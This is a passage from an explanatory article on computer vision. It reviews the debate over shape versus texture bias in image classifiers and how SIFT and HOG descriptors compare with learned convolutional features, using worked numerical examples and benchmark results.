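The two studies define texture in similar ways. Geirhos and colleagues call it an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere, and Burgert and colleagues describe it as repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail. Both descriptions fit a wall of bottles. But the experiments measure something narrower or broader than these definitions, depending on the image operation. Style transfer copies whole fragments of bottles, which then count as texture, while a bilateral filter leaves the bottles' outlines in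 place, so they count as shape in the suppression test.

Imagine a network that recognises bottles only by their necks, which are 60 pixels tall in its images:

| Test | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane shape with bottle texture | The image is full of bottle necks, so the network answers "bottle" | Biased towards texture |
| Bottle photograph, smoothed | The neck keeps its outline, so the answer is still right | Little reliance on texture |
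| Bottle photograph, shuffled in 37-pixel patches | Every neck is cut, so the network fails | Strong reliance on local shape |

The network is the same in every row, so the dispute is partly about whether to call a pattern of this size "texture" or "local shape".

The two studies agree more about how much networks use the overall arrangement of an object. The standard ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy when images are cut into a 3×3 grid and the pieces are shuffled, which Burgert and colleagues read as weak reliance on global shape. Geirhos and colleagues had cited networks' ability to recognise scrambled images as a sign that texture matters more than global shape. Both results fit the view that older convolutional networks depend mostly on local patterns, many of them too large to fit in a 37-pixel patch. The evidence does not support reading "biased towards texture" narrowly, as a reliance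 on surface textures such as fur and gravel.

### Two replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to make the manipulations equally strong. They replace shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly without creating seams, and they suppress texture with Gaussian blur. They then estimate how much each manipulation reduces the differences between categories.

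For this they describe each image with fixed wavelet measures, reduce these to at most 512 numbers, and find the directions that best separate the 16 categories in the original images. In this space, J is the scatter between category averages divided by the scatter within categories. Their Semantic Degradation Index is

$$SDI=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose one category has the values 1 and 3 along a direction, and another has 7 and 9. The category averages are 2 and 8, the scatter between categories is 36 and the scatter within them is 4, so J is 36/4 = 9. If blurring changes the values to 2 and 4 for the first category and 6 and 8 for the second, J falls to 16/4 = 4 and the index is 0.56.

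At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

The matching may not be the main reason for the reversal. At one fixed setting of each manipulation, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion, and three of the other four networks also kept more under distortion than under blur. The new manipulations also differ from the earlier ones. Distortion avoids the false edges that hurt ResNet-50 badly, and Gaussian blur weakens contours along with texture, as its gradient correlation of 0.579 in the earlier check shows.

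The index can rise simply because a manipulation has changed the images, even if their categories are as easy to recognise as before. It uses up to 512 numbers per image to separate only 800 images, and computes J for the originals on those same images. Under these conditions, even random numbers with no information about the categories would give a J of about 1.8, but their J for new images would be near 0. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the manipulations, networks, dataset and measures they used.

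In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to name both the shape and the texture category in each cue-conflict image. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. A person who cannot recognise the texture has little choice but to answer by shape, so the human score of 95.9% partly reflects how hard the textures are to identify.

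They also criticise the score because a network that correctly names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. The results also depend on which answers are permitted. When convolutional networks could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. When they could choose only among the benchmark's categories, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%.

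Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, tests the two cues in separate images. Shape images show white contours on black, and texture images consist of rearranged patches from inside an object. Each image's score is one divided by the rank of the correct class among all the network's answers. If the correct class ranks first, second and fourth in three images, the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. The texture preference is the average texture score divided by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. For ResNet-50 it is 0.49, close to an even balance, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

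This balance depends on the choice of classes. The shape images come from ten classes with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, and the texture images from ten others, such as strawberries. Easier texture classes would move the result towards texture even if the network stayed the same. The benchmark is more useful for comparing networks with each other. For example, convolutional architectures with larger receptive fields tended to have higher shape scores, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

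Kim and colleagues also tested the suppression measure of Burgert and colleagues on ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. It did not detect the expected shift towards shape in networks trained with shape-focused augmentation, which they count as a failure of the measure. But this assumes that the augmentation made the networks rely more on shape. In *The Shape of Events*, a network trained on stylised images reacted to shuffling much like an ordinary one, which suggests that the measure could be right.

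### Networks trained with language

CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million images with their captions, came closest to people in the suppression experiment. It kept 76% of its accuracy under local shape suppression, the same as people, and 95% under texture suppression. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions direct a network towards meaning rather than low-level detail. But DeiT, a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet, kept 73% and 93% respectively, so captions can account for only a small part of the gap between CLIP and the standard ResNet-50.

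On their own benchmark, Kim and colleagues found a significant shape preference in three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, but only one showed it on the cue-conflict images. Three versions of DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, also preferred shape on Kim and colleagues' benchmark. Large-scale training may therefore be enough to produce a shape preference without any text.

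The shape bias measured in vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, also depends on how the question is worded. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) asked such models to name either the shape or the texture category in cue-conflict images, and the wording of the request systematically shifted their answers. Neutral requests often gave results similar to requests for shape, while requests for texture changed the answers more. For two models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL-Chat 1.1, prompts found by an automatic search increased the texture bias more than handwritten ones did, although the search used the test images. Wording alone did not fundamentally change which cue the models relied on.

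## SIFT and HOG compared with learned features

Burgert and colleagues compared the brightness gradients of an altered photograph with those of the original to judge how much shape the alteration had preserved. Before 2012, many recognition programs used histograms of such gradients as their features. The two best known are SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), designed to find the same point in two photographs, and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), designed to find people.

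### How SIFT describes a point

*Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes a method that first searches for keypoints, places that a program can find again in another picture of the same scene. The program blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts neighbouring versions from each other. It treats a pixel as a candidate keypoint if its value in the resulting images is higher or lower than those of all 26 neighbours in position and blur. The amount of blur at which the point stands out gives its size.

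SIFT builds a histogram of gradient directions around each keypoint, with 36 bins of 10°. The highest peak gives the keypoint's main direction. For any other peak at least 80% as high, SIFT creates another keypoint at the same place, which happens at about 15% of points.

SIFT describes a keypoint using a 16×16 grid of gradient samples around it, rotated so that the keypoint's main direction becomes 0°. It divides the samples into a 4×4 grid of squares and makes a histogram of eight directions for each square, which gives 4×4×8 = 128 numbers. Gradients near the centre count more, and each gradient contributes to neighbouring squares and directions, so the numbers change gradually when the image shifts slightly.

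Finally, SIFT scales the 128 numbers to length one, lowers any value above 0.2 to 0.2, and scales them again. Suppose one entry is 10, 25 entries are 2 and the rest are zero. The first scaling gives 0.71 and 0.14, and after the other two steps the values are 0.27 and 0.19. If a change in lighting doubles the largest entry to 20, the final values are 0.41 and 0.18. The two descriptions are 0.14 apart, whereas without the limit they would be 0.32 apart.

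Lowe designed SIFT to tolerate several kinds of change in an image. Adding a constant to every pixel does not change the gradients, and multiplying every pixel by a constant cancels out when the descriptor is normalized. Measuring gradients relative to the keypoint's size and direction compensates for enlargement and rotation. A gradient can also move by up to four samples and still land in the same histogram. Lowe took the idea of allowing these shifts from a 1997 model of cells in the visual cortex. In that work, letting gradients shift raised the recognition of objects rotated by 20° in depth from 35% to 94%.

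SIFT tolerates changes of viewpoint only partially. When Lowe tilted flat surfaces by up to 50°, SIFT still matched more than half of the keypoints correctly.

Lowe designed the SIFT formula by hand but set its constants by experiment. He compared grid sizes by matching keypoints against a database of 40,000. A single histogram for the whole region did very badly, as one might expect from patches A and B in the first section, which have the same histogram. Results improved up to a 4×4 grid with eight directions. Finer grids could do worse because they were more sensitive to distortion. He also chose the limit of 0.2 by experiment, using photographs of the same objects under different lighting.

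### How HOG describes a window

HOG comes from *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) by Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs. It describes a whole window instead of looking for keypoints. A program slides this window over copies of the image at several sizes. According to the University of Maryland lecture slides *Histogram of Oriented Gradients*, the window is 64×128 pixels. The program divides it into cells of 8×8 pixels and makes a nine-bin gradient histogram for each.

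HOG then groups the cells into overlapping 2×2 blocks and scales each block separately. The window has 8×16 cells, which form 7×15 blocks. With four cells per block and nine histogram values per cell, the description has 7×15×4×9 = 3,780 numbers, although the cells contain only 128×9 = 1,152 values before scaling. Most cells appear in four blocks and are scaled by a different neighbourhood in each, so a bright patch on one side of a leg affects only some of the copies.

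Dalal and Triggs found that HOG's good results depended on fine gradients, fine orientation bins, fairly coarse cells and careful contrast normalization in overlapping blocks. The coarse cells let HOG tolerate small shifts. It has no built-in rotation invariance because it was designed to find people, who are usually upright, and it handles people of different sizes only because the window scans several resized copies of the image.

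### Both descriptors as convolutional networks

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, rewrote SIFT and HOG as small convolutional networks with fixed weights:

| Step in SIFT or HOG | Operation in a network |
|---|---|
| Measure the gradient along each direction | Convolution with fixed 3×3 filters |
| Assign the gradient to a direction | A modified ReLU |
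| Add up gradients within a cell | Convolution with fixed positive weights |
| Group cells into blocks | Convolution with fixed weights |
| Scale each block to length one | A normalisation layer, as in AlexNet |
| Limit values to 0.2 | Linear steps and a ReLU |

The last row works because 0.2 − ReLU(0.2 − x) equals x for small x and 0.2 for large x. The second row is harder. For a gradient **g** and K directions **u**<sub>k</sub>, the network can approximate SIFT's assignment by

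$$h_k=\max\left\{0,\ \langle\mathbf g,\mathbf u_k\rangle-a\,\|\mathbf g\|\right\},\qquad a=\cos\frac{2\pi}{K}.$$

The first term is the gradient's strength along direction k, and the second is a threshold. The lower-right inner pixel of patch A has a horizontal change of 30 and a vertical change of 40, so its gradient has size 50. Its strength along 0°, 45° and 90° is 30, 49.5 and 40. With eight directions, the threshold is 0.707×50 = 35.4. Subtracting it and setting negative results to zero leaves 0, 14.1 and 4.6, so the 45° direction gets about three times as much as the 90° direction. SIFT's rule splits the gradient according to its angle of 53°, which makes the ratio about 4.5.

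An ordinary ReLU unit has a constant threshold, but this unit's threshold rises with the size of the gradient. For their experiments, Mahendran and Vedaldi used modified components that reproduced the standard software's results exactly. They used dense SIFT, which is computed on a regular grid, so their network leaves out the search for keypoints and the rotation to a main direction. A fixed set of convolutions can't perform that rotation because its angle depends on the image.

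Within these limits, SIFT and HOG do the same kind of arithmetic as AlexNet. But AlexNet repeats filtering and ReLU through many layers and learns its weights, while the descriptors detect gradients once and then only pool, scale and cap them. The descriptors' filters are also much simpler, with at most four non-zero weights in a 3×3 direction filter, compared with 363 weights in each of AlexNet's first-layer filters.

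### Images rebuilt from descriptors and network layers

Mahendran and Vedaldi then compared what each representation discards. Let Φ₀ be the description of a photograph, whether from SIFT, HOG or one layer of AlexNet. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the image x to minimise

$$\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2+\lambda R(x).$$

The term R(x) favours smooth images with pixel values in a normal range, and λ sets its weight. Texture synthesis uses a similar search, but it matches statistics that discard position, whereas this search matches every number in the description.

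The researchers measured the distance between the descriptions of the rebuilt and original images and divided it by the average distance between different photographs. The table gives averages over 100 photographs, all with the same weight on smoothness:

| Representation | Error |
|---|---|
| HOG | 28.1% |
| HOG with SIFT's way of sharing gradients between directions | 10.7% |
| Dense SIFT | 10.9% |
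| AlexNet, first convolutional layer | 20.2% |
| AlexNet, third convolutional layer | 14.4% |
| AlexNet, fifth convolutional layer | 15.4% |
| AlexNet, last layer | 5.9% |

The error compares the representations of the rebuilt image and the photograph, so it can be low even when the two images look different. If a representation keeps only the sum of two pixels, the pairs (30, 70) and (50, 50) have the same representation, and the search can reach an error of zero with the wrong image. AlexNet's last layer has the lowest error in the table, but it has only 1,000 numbers for an image with more than 150,000 pixel values. Images rebuilt from it contain parts of the object, sometimes in several copies and at new positions.

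The images' appearance is therefore more informative. AlexNet's first few layers preserve the photograph almost exactly, and the later convolutional layers preserve it with increasing blur. Dense SIFT gives much more detailed images than HOG, although HOG distinguishes more directions. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute this to HOG's stronger block normalization.

Plain HOG's high error could have a simpler cause. It assigns each gradient entirely to one direction, so small changes to a pixel often leave the assignment unchanged but sometimes switch it abruptly, which makes the search difficult. Smoothing this step reduced the error from 28.1% to 10.7%. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), a longer study with a revised search, reports 36.6% for HOG, 11.6% for the smoothed version and 9.4% for dense SIFT, so the gap appears with both versions of the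 search.

*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) instead trains a network to turn descriptions back into images. This also works for the local binary pattern, the neighbour-comparison measure from the tumour section, which a gradient-based search cannot handle. But the network adds information it learned from photographs to what the descriptor supplies. For example, the study computes all its hand-designed descriptors from greyscale images, so any colour in their reconstructions must come from the network's training.

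Mahendran and Vedaldi cite work showing that carefully constructed noise can give almost any two images nearly the same SIFT features, and that imperceptible noise can change the class a network assigns to an image. They consider such noise very unlikely in natural images.

### Matching small patches

Reconstruction tests what a description retains, but SIFT's purpose is to match points between photographs. Researchers long disagreed about which descriptor did this best. *HPatches* (Balntas, Lenc and colleagues, 2017) lists five pairs of descriptors that different papers had ranked in opposite orders on the same benchmark.

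They trace the disagreement partly to settings that papers often leave out, such as the size of the region described around each keypoint. On one series of photographs, they changed only this setting. With the smallest region, SIFT scored 0.31 on an easy pair of images and 0.01 on the hardest. With a region 20 times as wide, it scored 0.87 and 0.50. Large regions are unusually helpful here because the scenes are flat, so the surroundings of a point change in the same way as the point itself.

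To remove such differences, HPatches supplies ready-made patches. It covers 116 scenes with six photographs each. The main change is lighting in 57 scenes and viewpoint in the other 59. The researchers found keypoints in one photograph and used the known geometry to locate the same places in the other five. They also randomly shifted, rotated and stretched the patches to imitate the errors of a real keypoint detector, with rotations of up to 10° at the easy level and 30° at the hardest.

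The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Patch verification** asks whether two patches show the same place.
- **Image matching** asks which patch in a second image matches a given one.
- **Patch retrieval** asks for the matches of a patch in a large pool from many images.

The score is the average precision. If a program ranks three candidates and the first and third are correct, the precision is 1 at the first correct answer and 2/3 at the second, for an average of 0.83.

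The descriptors' ranking changed from task to task. *From handcrafted to deep local features* (2018) reports that learned descriptors were best at patch verification, even though they had been trained on a different set of patches. But Balntas and colleagues also found that a simple normalisation could raise the hand-designed descriptors to the level of the learned ones. The comparison used early learned descriptors, such as DeepDesc and TFeat.

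### Recovering the position of a camera

A descriptor that scores well on image patches may not work well in an application, so Jin, Mishkin and colleagues (2020), in *Image Matching Across Wide Baselines*, measured how accurately a program can use matched points to work out the relative position and direction of two cameras. They used tourist photographs of 25 landmarks, taken with different cameras and from different viewpoints, in varying light and weather.

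The program matches each keypoint to the one with the most similar description in the other photograph. Many of these matches are wrong, so it uses RANSAC, which repeatedly picks a few matches at random, calculates the camera geometry from them and keeps the geometry that fits the most matches. If RANSAC needs seven matches and only 10% are correct, it picks seven correct ones about once in 10 million attempts.

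Lowe's ratio test rejects a match if the second-closest description is almost as close as the closest. In his experiments, it removed 90% of the wrong matches and less than 5% of the correct ones. At those rates, a set of 100 correct and 900 wrong matches is reduced to at least 95 correct and about 90 wrong, and RANSAC then picks seven correct ones about once in 100 attempts. A poorly chosen setting in these later steps can therefore outweigh the difference between two descriptors.

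Jin and colleagues score each method by its mean average accuracy, which is the share of image pairs with an error within a given angle, averaged over angles up to 10°. For example, if the errors on three pairs are 1°, 4° and 20°, the share is 1/3 for thresholds of 1° to 3° and 2/3 for 4° to 10°, so the average over whole degrees is 0.57. The table shows results for pairs of photographs with up to 8,000 keypoints each. RootSIFT divides each of SIFT's 128 numbers by their sum and takes the square root, so that a few large values have less influence.

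| Descriptor | How it was made | Exact search for matches | Faster, approximate search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RootSIFT | Designed by hand | 0.493 | 0.488 |
| HardNet | Learned, at SIFT's keypoints | 0.553 | 0.522 |
| SOSNet | Learned, at SIFT's keypoints | 0.558 | 0.518 |
| D2-Net | Learned, with learned keypoints | 0.251 | 0.205 |

HardNet and SOSNet outperform RootSIFT by 12% to 13%. Their lead shrinks to about 7% with the approximate search, and to about 5% when a program reconstructs a scene from up to 25 photographs instead of two. On an older set of patches, new learned descriptors had outperformed SIFT by a factor of up to 39. Jin and colleagues suspect that such large gains reflect overfitting, since researchers had trained and tested most learned descriptors on that same set, which has only three scenes.

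RootSIFT is itself a tuned version of SIFT. The group's results imply a score of about 0.458 for standard SIFT, so taking square roots closes more than a third of the gap to HardNet. Fixing the orientation of every keypoint, which suits these mostly upright photographs, and filling the freed places with new keypoints raised RootSIFT by another 3%. HardNet and SOSNet gained about as much, so the ranking didn't change. Rotation invariance apparently lowers scores only slightly when the photographs are upright.

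The highest scores came from learned patch descriptors at SIFT's keypoints. When Jin and colleagues gave HardNet the keypoints of a learned detector, Key.Net, its score seems to have fallen to about 0.50, barely above RootSIFT, although Key.Net was best at finding the same places twice. D2-Net was close to the best methods on the Lincoln Memorial statue but five times worse on the British Museum, so a comparison on one scene could have been misleading.

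The comparison may be biased because the correct camera positions come from a reconstruction program rather than from measurements, and that program might favour some descriptors. The researchers repeated the reconstruction of one scene with several descriptors. The runs mostly differed by less than 0.1°, and by about 0.3° at most for SuperPoint, another learned method. These differences are small compared with the 10° range of the score.

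The 2020 ranking of descriptors may not hold for current systems, because since 2021 networks such as LoFTR have matched two photographs without choosing keypoints first. The medical comparisons from 2025 and 2026 described earlier tested classification rather than matching, and neither hand-designed nor learned features did best in all of them.

### Differences between the two kinds of feature

| Property | SIFT and HOG | Learned features |
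|---|---|---|
| Orientations | Evenly spaced | Often uneven, as with InceptionV1's ten curve detectors |
| Colour | Not recorded | Recorded, for example by half of AlexNet's first layer |
| Tolerance to shifts | Fixed by the size of a cell | Increases with depth and with training in AlexNet |
| Changes in lighting | Overall brightness and contrast cancel, exactly in SIFT | Learned from varied photographs, sometimes helped by normalisation layers |
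| Training data | None for the weights | Determines the weights |
| Meaning of one number | Gradient strength in one direction and one cell | Unknown until someone tests it |

SIFT's invariances are built into its formula, so they hold for every image, including kinds absent from any training set. But they can't be switched off when the discarded property matters. For example, SIFT cannot distinguish a red flower from a green one of the same shape and brightness, while a network trained to classify flowers could learn to.

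The later steps can depend on their training data too. Jin and colleagues tested CNe, a network trained on SIFT matches to reject wrong ones. On pairs of photographs, it improved results for most hand-designed descriptors, by up to about 20%, but worsened them for nearly all learned descriptors.

SIFT's numbers also depend on each other more than the table suggests. In the earlier example with one large gradient, the 25 smaller entries fell from 0.19 to 0.18 although their own gradients had not changed. Each number gives a gradient's strength relative to the rest of the region, so it doesn't show whether the region's contrast is high or low.

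### Networks trained to predict HOG

Fixed descriptors can also serve as training targets for a network. In MaskFeat, which Chen Wei and colleagues introduced in 2021, a transformer sees an image or video with parts hidden and learns to predict the HOG values of those parts. The group compared five kinds of target and found that HOG worked particularly well for the computation it required. Scaling contrast locally was essential, as Dalal and Triggs had found for detecting people.

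HOG is a sensible prediction target because it leaves out details that the network could not predict from the visible parts of the image, such as the exact brightness of a hidden surface. But the network still has to use the surrounding image to predict hidden edges, for example by continuing the outline of a leg. MaskFeat's success therefore doesn't mean that the network's own features resemble HOG, since the network could predict gradient histograms well using units for legs, wheels or fur.
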